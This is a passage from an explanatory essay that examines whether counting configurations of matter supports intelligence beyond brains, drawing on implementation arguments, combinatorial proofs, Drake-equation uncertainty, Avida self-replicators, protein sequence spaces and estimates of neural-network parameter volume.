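A more serious threat to the count comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1988 argument that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of internal states and fixed rules for moving between them. John Searle made a similar claim in 1992. If they are right, and if a mind depends only on the computation a system carries out, then a rock implements whatever automaton makes a brain intelligent. Nearly every configuration would then be generally intelligent, so the fraction f would be close to 1 instead of tiny, and the conclusion that things other than brains can be intelligent would be true but worthless.

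Putnam's claim relies on a very permissive account of implementation, on which an object implements a computation if someone can label its physical states so that they occur in the same order as the computation's states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* illustrates this with a rock that warms up in the morning sun, passing through temperatures T, T+1, T+2 and T+3. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so if its output feeds back into its input, it produces 0, 1, 0, 1. If we label T and T+2 as "0", and T+1 and T+3 as "1", the rock has gone through the same sequence as the gate.

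David Chalmers replied that implementation also requires the right behaviour in cases that didn't happen. To implement a NOT gate, an object would have to go from any state labelled "0" into a state labelled "1", whatever else was happening. A real NOT gate does this at any time of day, but the rock may cool down instead if it is at temperature T in the evening. Chalmers also requires the object to have separate physical parts that correspond to the parts of the computation, which rules out many other loose matches.

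The same reply applies to conversation. Someone could take a transcript of 1,000 characters and label 1,000 successive temperatures of the rock with them. The rock would then "produce" the transcript, but the labeller had to have it first. If the other person had asked a different question, the rock would have warmed up in the same way. The rock matches one of 10^1,477 possible strings, whereas a machine that can converse has to respond suitably to whichever string it receives.

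Chalmers's requirement still allows ordinary objects to perform some computations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even on the stricter accounts everything performs at least some computations, which some philosophers still find too permissive. This is compatible with the combinatorial argument, which requires only that most objects don't perform the particular computations that make a system generally intelligent.

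Definitions based on performance need a similar safeguard. To test a rock at chess, you must first decide how to input your move and which of the rock's states stand for which replies. If you matched states to replies after seeing the position, the rock could seem to play brilliantly because you would be choosing its moves.

### Where to draw the line

Someone might still object that general intelligence comes in degrees, so it makes no sense to ask how many configurations have it. Several researchers agree that it comes in degrees. Chollet calls general intelligence a spectrum rather than something a system either has or lacks. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) counts the continuity of Legg and Hutter's score as an advantage over a test that a machine passes or fails. According to *Defining AI Agents*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised Morris and colleagues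 for dividing systems into only "narrow" and "general", and proposed five levels of generality instead.

When a property comes in degrees, one can still count the things that have it to at least a given degree. "Tall" is vague, but a definite number of people are over 180 centimetres. Similarly, one can choose a way of scoring configurations and count how many score at least t. Biochemists do this with molecules when they measure functional information.

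Raising t can only lower the count or leave it unchanged. If t is low enough for a thermostat to qualify, there are certainly intelligent things other than brains, but this is of no interest. If t is above the score of the best human brain, brains are no longer an existence proof and premise 1 fails. The argument is useful only for values of t that at least some brains reach and simple devices don't.

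Choosing t is harder when a system is good at some things and bad at others. *A Definition of AGI* found that the AI systems of 2025 were narrower than well-educated people overall but far better at some specific tasks. Suppose system A scores 90 for mathematics and 40 for planning, while system B scores 60 for each. Only A passes if the standard is an average of at least 62, but only B passes if the standard is at least 50 in both.

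People can therefore agree about everything a machine can do and still disagree about whether to count it as generally intelligent. They may not need to settle this to reach the weaker conclusion that something other than a brain could be generally intelligent. A machine that did at least as well as a typical adult in every subject would meet either kind of standard, provided that a typical adult would meet it too.

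## Why a small fraction of a huge space need not be a large number

A combination lock with 20 dials, each numbered from 0 to 9, has 10^20 settings, and only one opens it. Adding ten dials raises the number of settings to 10^30, but still only one opens the lock, so the fraction that open it falls from 10^−20 to 10^−30.

The same could be true of matter. The count N × f is large only if f is much bigger than 1/N, and it grows with the space only if f shrinks more slowly than N grows. In logarithms,

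log10(N × f) = log10 N + log10 f

where log10 f is negative. For an ordinary lock the two terms cancel, however many dials there are.

Other locks behave differently. If only the first 20 dials control the bolt, each additional dial can be in any position and so multiplies the number of working settings by ten. In another kind of lock, a setting works only if the positions of every two dials are compatible, and the manufacturer decides at random which positions are compatible, with a one-in-ten chance for any two. With d dials there are d(d − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of working settings is 10^(d − d(d − 1)/2), which soon falls far below one as d grows.

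| Type of lock | Expected working settings with 20 dials | With 30 dials |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 |
| Only the first 20 dials control the bolt | 1 | 10^10 |
| Every pair of dials must be compatible | 10^−170 | 10^−405 |

An intelligent machine resembles more than one of these locks. The colour of its casing is like a dial that does nothing. A part that has to work properly with every other part is like a dial in the last row, which is one reason engineers build machines from modules that interact with only a few others. N can be large in every row of the table, so premise 2 (that N is enormous) doesn't by itself support premise 3 (that N × f is large).

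### Many chances and no successes

Arbital counts 2^1,000,000,000 chances for some mind design to have a given property, but concludes only that we can "maybe" find a special design that lacks a property we dislike. A large number of chances doesn't by itself make at least one success likely, because all the candidates can fail for the same reason. For example, none of the roughly 5 × 10^99 even numbers between 2 and 10^100 is prime, because all of them are divisible by 2.

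Every candidate in a large space can fail even when the reason isn't obvious. If you mark six points on a sheet of paper and join each pair with either a red or a blue line, there are 15 lines and so 2^15 = 32,768 ways to colour them. None of these colourings avoids having three points joined by three lines of the same colour. Five lines leave any given point, so at least three of them have the same colour, say red. If a red line joins any two of the points at the far ends of those three lines, those two points and the original one form a red triangle. If not, the three far points form a blue triangle.

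A larger space can contain fewer successes. With five points, 12 of the 1,024 colourings avoid a one-coloured triangle. With 100 points, there are about 10^1,490 colourings, and none avoids one.

Many chances do make a success likely if the candidates are independent trials and each has a high enough probability of success. If N candidates each succeed with probability p, independently of one another, then the probability of at least one success is

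1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−N × p)

where the approximation holds for small p. With N = 10^30 and p = 10^−29, success is 99.995% likely. With p = 10^−32 it is only 1% likely. So we need to know p even when the trials are independent.

If they aren't independent, the formula can be badly wrong. In a lottery where each number has a one-in-ten-million chance of winning, someone who buys a billion tickets with the same number will hold an average of 100 winning tickets per draw. But their chance of holding any winning tickets is still one in ten million, because the tickets all win or lose together.

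Mind designs are more like these tickets than like independent trials. A particular design either would be intelligent or wouldn't, so its "probability" of being intelligent is only someone's confidence that it would be. The reasons for doubt often apply to many designs at once. Someone who isn't sure whether digital computers can be intelligent at all has the same doubt about every program, and considering more programs won't reduce it.

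Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, use a version of the formula to estimate the probability that Earth would have received a signal from another civilisation by now. They assume that life evolves independently on each planet but at the same average rates. This is reasonable once the rates are fixed, since an accident on one planet doesn't affect another. But nobody knows the rates, and if life requires an extraordinarily unlikely chemical reaction, that is true on every planet. Spahn and Teufl therefore run their model for many choices of the rates. The median probability of contact was below 0.42, even though they assumed habitable planets are common.

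*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (Kipping and Lewis, 2024) applies a thought experiment by the physicist Edwin Jaynes to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). Someone gives you a jar of an unknown chemical and a long row of beakers of water. Because the same unknown chemical goes into every beaker, you should expect, before trying any, that it will dissolve in almost all of them or almost none. It would dissolve in about half only if it were so finely balanced that small differences in temperature or pressure decided the result.

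Jaynes proposed giving each possible fraction x a probability density proportional to 1/√(x(1 − x)), which is highest near 0 and near 1. Under this formula, a fraction below 1% is as likely as one between 45% and 55%. Adding a thousand more beakers does not make the chemical more soluble.

### When most of the details don't matter

There is a version of premise 3 that does follow from a large space. Suppose that n independent choices with two options each specify a design, and that being intelligent requires a particular option for K of them and leaves the others free. The fraction of designs that are intelligent is 2^(−K), and the number is

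2^n × 2^(−K) = 2^(n − K)

Even if intelligence required particular settings for 900 million of Arbital's billion binary choices, there would still be 2^100,000,000 intelligent designs, a number about 30 million digits long. The fraction f of designs that are intelligent would be about 10^(−271,000,000). So f can be extremely small while the number of intelligent designs is enormous, as premise 3 requires.

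The count grows with n because K stays the same, as in the lock where only the first 20 dials matter. If each new choice also had to be right, K would grow as fast as n, and the count would stay the same. Choices in a real design also interact, so one that looks free may stop being free once the designer has made another. For example, whether a circuit uses valves or transistors affects which voltages will work.

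*The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (Lacki 2016) applies the same formula to planets. If intelligent life requires K independent conditions (Lacki writes N), each with a probability of one half, it arises on a fraction 2^(−K) of planets. Ten conditions give one planet in 1,024, a hundred give about one in 10^30, and several thousand give a fraction below 10^−1,000. Lacki suggests that much of the disagreement over alien life is about the number of conditions.

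He also points out that each irrelevant detail in a description makes the space and the target larger by the same factor. This increases the count 2^(n − K), as the favourite numbers did in Yampolskiy's proof, but doesn't change the probability.

Borges's Library of Babel shows that the items in such a count may differ very little. Suppose one of its books is a readable novel that fills all 1,312,000 characters. Changing one character to any of the 24 others gives about 31 million more books, all still readable. With exactly 100 misprints, or about one every four pages, the novel has about 10^592 versions, far more than the number of particles in the observable universe. Versions of this one novel are therefore enough to make the number of readable books Vast in Dennett's sense.

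All 2^(n − K) intelligent designs could be nearly identical copies of the same brain, if the free choices only determine details such as the exact paths of small blood vessels.

Now suppose there are two separate ways to be intelligent. A design has 1,000 choices. Being a brain fixes 400 of them, and being a certain kind of electronic machine fixes 500, at least one of them differently. There are then 2^600, or about 4 × 10^180, brain designs and 2^500, or about 3 × 10^150, electronic ones. The electronic machines make up less than one in 10^30 of the intelligent designs, so premise 4, that brains are only a small part of f, is false, even though an enormous number of intelligent designs aren't brains.

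Premise 4 is therefore stronger than the conclusion requires. Non-brains can be a tiny minority of intelligent designs and still be numerous. But the conclusion does require evidence that there is a second way to be intelligent, and neither a large n nor a large number of brains provides it.

### Proofs that use counting successfully

Mathematicians sometimes prove that something exists by counting, without finding an example. In 1947 Paul Erdős used this method on a larger version of the problem with red and blue lines. If every pair of 32 points is joined by a red or blue line, there are about 2 × 10^149 ways to colour the lines. Erdős's method shows that in at least one of these colourings, no group of ten points has all 45 of the lines between them in the same colour.

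Suppose a coin toss decides the colour of each line:

- There are 64,512,240 ways to choose ten points from 32.
- The probability that a given group is one-coloured is 2 × (1/2)^45, or about 5.7 × 10^−14.
- The average number of one-coloured groups is therefore about 64,512,240 × 5.7 × 10^−14 ≈ 3.7 × 10^−6.

The number of one-coloured groups in a colouring is always a whole number, so if every colouring had at least one, the average would be at least 1. The average is only about 0.000004, so some colouring has none. The groups overlap and so are not independent, but this doesn't affect the calculation, because averages add up whether or not events are independent.

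The proof requires the average to be below one, and having 10^149 colourings is not enough by itself. With six points, a colouring has on average 20 × 1/4 = 5 one-coloured triangles, and every colouring has at least one. With five points, the average is 10 × 1/4 = 2.5, but some colourings have none. When the average is one or more, this method can't determine whether such a colouring exists.

Erdős's calculation also implies that nearly all colourings succeed, since at most about four in a million contain a one-coloured group. That makes it a poor model for intelligence, which almost no configuration has. Claude Shannon's 1949 proof about circuits is a closer model because it compares the sizes of two sets.

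A Boolean function gives an output of 0 or 1 for each combination of inputs, which are also 0 or 1. With 20 inputs there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations, and therefore 2^1,048,576 functions. Shannon showed that most functions need very large circuits, because there are too few small circuits to compute more than a small fraction of the functions. He counted circuits made of relay contacts, but the calculation is simpler for gates with two inputs.

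There are 16 types of two-input gate. In a circuit with s gates, each gate input can come from one of the 20 original inputs or from one of the gates, so the number of circuits is at most

(16 × (s + 20)^2)^s

For s = 30,000 this is less than 2^1,012,500. Each circuit computes at most one function, so 30,000 gates are enough for fewer than one in 2^36,000 of the functions. The proof shows that functions needing more gates exist, without identifying any of them.

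Someone could prove the combinatorial argument's conclusion in the same way, by showing that at least A configurations are generally intelligent, at most B are brains, and A is greater than B. Biologists might help find B. But nobody has proved a value for A without starting from known brains, and a count that starts from brains can't exceed the number of brains. Erdős had an exact average and Shannon had a strict upper limit, while the combinatorial argument relies on a guess that f is not too small.

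Shannon's result is also a reason for caution about that guess. Nearly all the possible ways of responding to 20 inputs need a machine with more than 30,000 gates. The behaviours people care about may well need fewer, since they tend to have patterns that a machine can exploit. But the number of possible machines doesn't guarantee that one of a practical size will do what you want.

### What we can infer when we don't know the fraction

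A defender of premise 3 might admit that f is unknown, but say that N is so large that the count is probably large anyway. People often reason this way about aliens. Spahn and Teufl write that the "sheer number" of habitable planets could make another civilisation possible or even likely, despite a very small probability on each planet.

Lacki estimates that the observable universe has roughly 10^21 rocky planets where intelligent life could have developed. Astronomers know this number to within about a factor of ten, but he calls it useless unless we know the probability of intelligence arising on such a planet. If that probability were 10^−100, the expected number of planets with intelligent life would be 10^−79.

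*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) examines how uncertain odds affect the inference. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that the universe is full of civilisations and the lack of any sign of them. The expectation usually comes from the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which stars form by other factors, such as the fraction of habitable planets that develop life and how long a civilisation sends out signals.

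"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" describes a toy example in which nine factors multiply together to give the probability of intelligent life at each of 100 billion stars. If every factor is exactly 0.1, the probability is one in a billion per star. The expected number of civilisations is then 100, and the probability that there are none is only 3.7 × 10^−44. If each factor could instead be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely, its average is still 0.1. The expected number of civilisations is also still 100, but the probability that there are none rises to 21.45%.

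The difference comes from cases where several factors are small at once. Half the time, the nine factors give an expected number below about nine, but occasional very high values raise the average to 100. Replacing each factor with its average hides this spread.

In their main model, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used ranges that reflect how much scientists disagree about each factor. The mean number of civilisations in the galaxy was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. They put the probability that humanity is alone in the galaxy at 52%, and in the observable universe at 38%. When they took into account that nobody has detected aliens, these probabilities rose to 53–99.6% for the galaxy and 39–85% for the observable universe, depending on how they modelled the lack of detections.

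The same thing happens with configurations of matter. Let N = 10^100, and suppose that log10 f is equally likely to be anywhere between −200 and 0. The mean value of N × f is

10^100 ÷ (200 × ln 10) ≈ 2 × 10^97

This supports premise 3 less strongly than it seems to, because N × f is below one whenever f is below 10^−100, which has a probability of one half. Values of f above one in a thousand contribute 99.9% of the mean, though they have a probability of only 1.5%.

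The answer of one half isn't reliable either, because it depends on choosing −200 as the lowest possible value of log10 f. Tegmark used a similar distribution to argue that we are probably alone in the observable universe. Lacki objects that this distribution has no natural lower limit. If the limit comes from the total number of configurations of the observable universe, the probability of aliens falls to around 10^−122, and no realistic evidence could persuade someone who started with that probability.

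Lacki instead spreads the uncertainty over the number of conditions that intelligence requires, so that 10 to 100 conditions is about as likely as 100 to 1,000. With this distribution and a lower limit based on the number of possible genomes, he gets an 18% probability that there are aliens in the observable universe. Other assumptions give probabilities from 1.4% to 47%.

The table applies both distributions to a space of 10^100 configurations. It gives the probability that N × f is at least one.

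| Lowest possible f | log10 f equally likely to be anywhere in the range | Lacki's distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−100 | 100% | 100% |
| 10^−200 | 50% | 89% |
| 10^−1,000 | 10% | 70% |
| 10^−1,000,000 | 0.01% | 37% |

N is the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from assumptions about f.

The results of Sandberg, Drexler and Ord have a similar weakness. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, reproduced their model and found that most of the very low values came from one factor, the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins. The distribution for this factor is so wide that one standard deviation changes the rate at which life begins by a factor of about 5 × 10^21. Someone who is more confident that life begins easily will get a much lower probability that we are alone. This weakens the figures of 52% and 38%,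 but we still can't infer from the large number of planets that we are not alone, because confidence that life begins easily has to come from chemistry and biology.

### What one known success adds

Brains exist, so the count is at least one. In the example with N = 10^100, this rules out every value of f below 10^−100. If the remaining values of log10 f are still equally likely, the probability that the count exceeds a million is now 94%, which makes Premise 3 look much safer.

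Baak and Snoek apply this reasoning to aliens. They argue that the Drake equation covers all civilisations, including ours, so any estimate has to allow for the one we know exists. If a model's expected number of civilisations in the observable universe is n, the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−n). They exclude models in which n is below 0.051, because that probability is then below 5%. In their version of the calculation by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, excluding these models reduces the probability that we are alone in the observable universe from 26% to 2.4%. Even if the expected number is only one, they find a 42% probability that there is at least one civilisation besides ours.

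Kipping and Lewis take the opposite view and call our existence a "completely useless datum", because we could not have observed anything else. Baak and Snoek acknowledge that statisticians and philosophers disagree about this.

A different limitation matters more for the combinatorial argument. Baak and Snoek note that if there are several classes of habitable planet, humanity's existence sets a lower limit on the number of civilisations only for planets like Earth. The other classes could contribute none. Similarly, the existence of brains sets a lower limit on b, the fraction of the space that brains take up, but not on f − b, the fraction that is intelligent without being a brain.

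Suppose that f − b is separately uncertain, and that its base-10 logarithm is equally likely to be anywhere between −200 and 0. With N = 10^100, N × (f − b) has a 50% probability of being below one. Finding another 10^40 configurations of brains would not change this. The 94% figure was correct for intelligent configurations as a whole, but it is compatible with all of them being brains.

Knowing about brains can change our estimate of f − b if the two are connected. Jaynes thought you could learn a good deal about the rest of the row from a single result with his unknown chemical. On his formula, seeing it dissolve in one beaker raises the expected share of beakers in which it dissolves from 50% to 75%. But all of his beakers contain water. If the next one contained oil, you would need to know something about why the chemical dissolved in water to predict whether it would dissolve in oil.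 Similarly, brains are evidence about computers to the extent that computers can share whatever makes brains intelligent.

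## Spaces in which the fraction has been measured

No one has measured what fraction of configurations are generally intelligent. But researchers have measured or estimated the fraction that can do simpler things, in spaces of computer programs, proteins and neural networks. Their results show how the fraction can change as a space grows, and whether the configurations that succeed are all of one kind.

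### Functional information

In 2003 the biochemist Jack Szostak proposed a way to express the rarity of a function in bits, which he called functional information. Hazen and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, define it for any set of N configurations as

I(E) = −log2(M(E) ÷ N)

where E is a level of performance at some task and M(E) is the number of configurations that perform at least that well. M(E) ÷ N is the fraction f for that task, so each extra bit means that f is half as large.

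Their first example is a ten-letter message to the fire department about a fire at the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. "FIREONMAIN" would work, and so would "MAINSTFIRE" and some misspelled versions. They guess that about 1,000 of the 26^10 ≈ 1.4 × 10^14 possible strings would bring a quick response. The functional information is then log2(1.4 × 10^14 ÷ 1,000), or about 37 bits. (They give 36, which is a small slip in the arithmetic.)

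The formula can be turned round to give the count:

M(E) = 2^(log2 N − I(E))

In these terms, premise 3 is that I is large for general intelligence but well below log2 N. I corresponds to K, the number of choices that had to be right in the model with n binary choices, but it doesn't require the choices to be independent.

If every configuration qualifies, I is zero. If exactly one does, I has its maximum value, log2 N. If none does, the formula requires the logarithm of zero, so I is undefined. We therefore have to know that at least one configuration works before we can calculate functional information, so we can't use it to show that a new kind of success exists.

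Functional information (I) also depends on the standard of performance. Some RNA molecules bind to GTP, a small molecule cells use for energy. Hazen and colleagues report that binding ten times as strongly requires about ten more bits of it, which makes such RNA molecules about 1,000 times rarer.

The formula applies to almost anything. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023) extends it to sand dunes, whose "function" can be to persist through disturbances. But calculating an exact value requires knowing every configuration in the space and how well each performs, and few interesting spaces are small enough for that.

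### Programs that copy themselves

One space that is small enough comes from Avida, a simulated world in which short computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Its programming language has 26 instructions, which researchers label with the letters a to z. C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017), in *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, generated every program of eight instructions and checked which ones could copy themselves and spread. There are 26^8 = 208,827,064,576 such programs, and 914 of them could do it, or about one in 228 million. (At one point in their discussion they give the total as 2.8 × 10^11, but 26^8 is 2.09 × 10^11, the figure they use elsewhere.)

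They also tested all eight billion or so programs of seven instructions and found no self-replicators. C G and Adami (2021), in *Information-theoretic characterization of the complete genotype-phenotype map of a complex pre-biotic world*, tested all programs of nine instructions. Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, randomly sampled a billion programs of 15 instructions and found 58 self-replicators.

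| Instructions | Programs (N) | Self-replicators | Fraction | Functional information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.03 × 10^9 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| 8 | 2.09 × 10^11 | 914 | 1 in 228 million | 27.8 bits |
| 9 | 5.43 × 10^12 | 36,171 | 1 in 150 million | 27.2 bits |
| 15 | 1.68 × 10^21 | about 10^14, from the sample | 1 in 17 million | 24.0 bits |

None of the eight billion candidates in the first row succeeded. In the other rows, the fraction rises with the length of the program, so the number of successes grows faster than the number of possible programs. If the ninth instruction did nothing, like the extra dials that don't affect the lock's bolt, and could only go at the end, there would be 914 × 26 = 23,764 self-replicators of nine instructions. The actual number is about one and a half times that, probably in part because a spare instruction can also go in the middle.

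The row for 15 instructions also shows how misleading it can be to estimate the fraction from a single known success. Avida's designers had written a self-replicator of that length by hand. According to *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (LaBar, Adami and Hintze, 2015), the designers assumed that self-replicators were too rare for a random process to find. If theirs had been the only one of that length, the fraction would have been 26^−15, or about 6 × 10^−22, but the sample gives a fraction about 10^14 times larger. Part of the difference may be due to changes in the instruction set since Avida began in 1993.

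A program's success depends on what its instructions do as well as on their order. Adami and LaBar point out that self-replicators would be very easy to find if a single letter meant "replicate the entire sequence it is in". With one such letter among the 26, the fraction of eight-letter programs that contain it would be

1 − (25/26)^8 ≈ 27%

The programs would be the same strings as before, but the machine that runs them would do most of the copying work that they used to do.

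### How the successes cluster

C G and colleagues linked any two of their 914 self-replicators that differed in one instruction, which gave 41 clusters. Twenty clusters had only one member, and the four largest held nearly three quarters of the programs.

The 914 programs may represent only two designs. All of them contain the three instructions that set aside memory, copy an instruction and split off the offspring, but they fall into two types, each with its own characteristic pairs of instructions. No cluster contains both types. Changing one instruction at a time can't turn a program of one type into the other without passing through programs that don't work, at least if the length stays at eight. When C G and colleagues let the programs evolve, only one type acquired the ability to do logical calculations.

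Avida's programs run in a loop, so some are rotated versions of others. Among programs of nine instructions, treating rotated versions as one program leaves 30,547 self-replicators in 84 clusters, the largest of which holds 27,753 (91%). If rotated versions count separately, the four largest clusters hold 87% of the self-replicators, according to *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations* (2021).

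A nine-instruction program has 9 × 25 = 225 neighbours that differ from it by one instruction. C G and Adami found that 74 neighbours of the most robust self-replicator also self-replicate. That is about one in three, compared with one in 150 million among all nine-instruction programs. None of the least robust self-replicator's neighbours self-replicate.

Anyone who searches near a known success, such as a brain, will therefore tend to find more successes of the same kind, but will learn little about whether a second cluster exists elsewhere.

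### Proteins

Proteins are chains of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. A chain of 80 amino acids therefore has 20^80 ≈ 10^104 possible sequences. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody can make and test them all.

Keefe and Szostak (2001), in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, made about 6 × 10^12 random chains of 80 amino acids and looked for ones that bind to ATP, the molecule that cells use most often to carry energy. They attached each chain to the RNA that encoded it, so they could copy and identify any chain that worked. They passed the chains over a surface coated with ATP, kept the ones that stuck, copied them and repeated the process. They found four new ATP-binding proteins that seemed unrelated to one another and to any known biological protein.

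From this they estimated that about one random chain in 10^11 has a given function of this kind, which is about 37 bits of functional information. Four successes in 6 × 10^12 would give one in 1.5 × 10^12, so the estimate is about 15 times higher than the survivors alone suggest. A higher figure is reasonable if the procedure loses many working proteins along the way. Taking it at face value, the number of 80-link chains that bind ATP is

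10^104 × 10^−11 = 10^93

There are reasons to think the true fraction is lower. Brem (2001), in *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins*, reports that 6.2% of the chains stuck to the surface after eight rounds of selection, but that these proteins appeared to use their attached RNA to do so. She notes that, strictly speaking, 10^11 chains without RNA might not contain one that works. The best binder came only after further mutation and selection. *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein* explains that this protein, unlike many natural ones, needs a high concentration of ATP to stay folded and dissolved. Even if the fraction were a million times smaller, 10^87 sequences would still bind ATP.

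In 2004 the molecular biologist Douglas Axe published a far lower estimate for a different task. He studied part of beta-lactamase, an enzyme that bacteria use to destroy penicillin and similar antibiotics. He worked in several steps:

1. He compared related natural enzymes to find the pattern of water-attracting and water-repelling amino acids along the chain.
2. He took a version of the enzyme that followed this pattern but worked only weakly.
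3. In four experiments, he randomly replaced a group of ten amino acids, keeping to the pattern, and checked how often the enzyme still worked at a low level.
4. He extended the results to the whole chain and concluded that about one in 10^64 of the sequences that follow the pattern would work.
5. He allowed for the rarity of suitable patterns and for other folds (three-dimensional shapes) that might do the same job. This gave a fraction that could be as low as one in 10^77.

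Step 4 magnifies small errors. If the chain has about 150 amino acids, it has 15 groups of ten, and a fraction of 10^−64 for the whole chain means an average of about one in 18,000 per group. If the true average were ten times higher, the fraction for the whole chain would be 10^15 times higher, or about 10^−49. The calculation also assumes that the four groups tested are representative of the others.

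The two estimates differ by a factor of 10^66, but they measure different things. Keefe and Szostak looked for proteins that bind to a molecule, which is easier than breaking one apart, as Axe's enzyme does. They accepted proteins of any shape and found some that worked but were unlike anything in nature. Axe started from one known enzyme and had to estimate how many unfamiliar proteins might also work. That enzyme was weak, which may also have made working sequences look rarer, since a change that a sturdier enzyme would survive can disable a weak one. However, Axe counted even low activity as success.

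Critics have also objected to how people use the figure. In *Folds vs. Functions*, a thread on the forum Peaceful Science, one critic accuses a biologist who argues against unguided evolution of switching between folds and functions. The distinction matters because a particular fold can be very rare even when its function is much less rare, if many other folds can perform the same function.

Experiments on another enzyme, chorismate mutase, suggest a fraction of around one in 10^23, so there may be no typical figure even for enzymes. The fraction also depends on the pool of sequences. In *Comparison of the Frequency of Functional SH3 Domains*, researchers enriched working versions of a small protein from a library built with one limited set of amino acids, but failed with a library built from another.

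Premise 3's pattern holds on either estimate. There are 20^150 ≈ 10^195 chains of 150 amino acids, so even Axe's fraction leaves

10^195 × 10^−77 = 10^118

working sequences. This is an extrapolation, not a count of proteins that anyone has seen, and a great many of those sequences could be minor variations on one enzyme.

### Neural networks

A neural network's behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called its parameters. They start out random, and training adjusts them until the network does its task well. Each setting of all the parameters is a configuration, so one can ask how likely random starting values are to produce a network that performs as well as a trained one.

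Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the fraction for Pythia 31M, a very small language model with roughly 31 million parameters. They counted a parameter setting as a success if it behaved almost exactly like the trained model, meaning that the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' predictions over a sample of text was below 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits). KL divergence is zero when two models give every possible next word the same probability, and it grows as their predictions move apart.

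Their method treats the successful settings as a region of space around the trained model and estimates its size:

1. Start at the trained model's parameters and pick a random direction, which means changing all the parameters at once in some fixed proportion.
2. Move in that direction until the divergence reaches 0.01 nats, and record the distance.
3. Work out how likely the random starting process is to land along that line within that distance.
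4. Repeat for many directions, and combine the results to get the probability of landing anywhere in the region.

The region's volume is hard to estimate because the region extends much further in some directions than in others. In n dimensions, a direction's contribution to the volume grows roughly as the nth power of the distance the region extends that way. With 31 million dimensions, a direction in which the region extends 1% further contributes about 1.01^31,000,000 ≈ 10^134,000 times as much. A few rare directions can therefore account for nearly all the volume, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them. Scherlis and Belrose reduced the problem by sampling more often in directions where the model's behaviour changes slowly, then correcting for the resulting bias. They found these directions using information that a common training method already records.

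The resulting probability was about one in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), a one followed by 360 million zeros. This is about as likely as correctly guessing a particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. It corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits.

The true probability could be much higher. The method almost never overestimates by much, since the chance of overestimating by a factor of 10^m is at most one in 10^m, but it can underestimate by millions of powers of ten. It also covers only one region of parameter settings. Reordering the units in one layer of a network, along with their connections, gives a network that behaves identically but has its parameters in different places, and a layer of 100 units has about 10^158 possible orders. Many other settings might also predict text as well as Pythia does while making different predictions.

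The probability also depends on the cutoff for counting a network as similar. Scherlis and Belrose found that it grew roughly as the cutoff to the power n/2, where n is the number of parameters. Raising the cutoff from 0.01 to 0.1 nats would therefore make success about 10^15,500,000 times more likely, but would remove only about 4% of the 360 million zeros after the decimal point.

Multiplying this probability by the number of settings doesn't give a valid count, because the starting process doesn't give every setting equal weight and the probability is only a lower bound. If each parameter is a 32-bit number, there are at most 2^(32 × 31,000,000) ≈ 10^(3.0 × 10^8) settings, and multiplying gives 10^(−6 × 10^7). This is far less than one, but the true count is at least one because it includes the trained model.

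Another of their results bears on whether general abilities are rarer than narrow ones. They trained one image classifier normally and "poisoned" another by rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of images. Both did well on the ordinary training images, but the poisoned one did worse on new images, and by the end of training the region around it was smaller. This fits the *volume hypothesis*, which holds that networks generalise well largely because settings that generalise take up more room than settings that merely fit the training data. Scherlis and Belrose say more research is needed to confirm any particular version of it. If it is right, then among networks that do equally well in training, one that copes with new cases can be easier to find by chance than one that doesn't.

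Choosing parameters at random can produce a working network if the task is easy enough. Scherlis and Belrose describe earlier work by Chiang and colleagues, who tried random parameters until a network fitted its training data. On very simple tasks, these networks handled new examples about as well as networks trained normally.

### From simple functions to general intelligence

Successes make up a small fraction of each of these spaces, but there are many of them once the configurations are large enough. General intelligence could follow the same pattern. But researchers chose functions that they knew or had good reason to think were possible, so the pattern can't show that a harder function has any solutions beyond the known ones.

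The more useful evidence is that searches that covered a whole space, or sampled it at random, found more than one kind of solution: two types of self-replicator in Avida and four unrelated proteins that bind ATP. Hazen and colleagues describe 11 classes of RNA that bind GTP. *Fitness Landscapes of Functional RNAs* reports that researchers in another laboratory tested nearly all of the 2.8 × 10^14 RNA molecules that are 24 letters long for the same ability and also found several solutions. If simple functions usually have several kinds of solution, it would be a little surprising if intelligence had only one.

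This is an argument by analogy, and raising the standard can weaken it. Hazen and colleagues ran ten million random Avida programs of 300 instructions and counted how many times each performed the logical operation NAND. As expected, fewer programs reached higher counts, but the number of programs dropped suddenly just above 48 operations and again just above 58. Hazen and colleagues suggest that the successful programs form separate groups, or "islands", with different maximums, so one island drops out when the standard exceeds 48 operations and another when it exceeds 58.

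Brains could be the only kind of matter that can be generally intelligent. Many other kinds can do simple information processing, but they could all fall short of general intelligence. Ruling this out would require evidence about what those systems can do at their best.

Random sampling won't give a useful estimate of the fraction f for intelligence. If n random trials all fail, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that f is below about 3/n. A trillion failures would show that f is probably below 3 × 10^−12, which nobody doubts for intelligence. Testing for intelligence is also much slower. A computer can check an Avida program in a fraction of a second, and a surface coated with ATP can be used to test trillions of proteins at once, whereas a newborn baby needs years to show what it can learn.

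### The human genome as a ceiling

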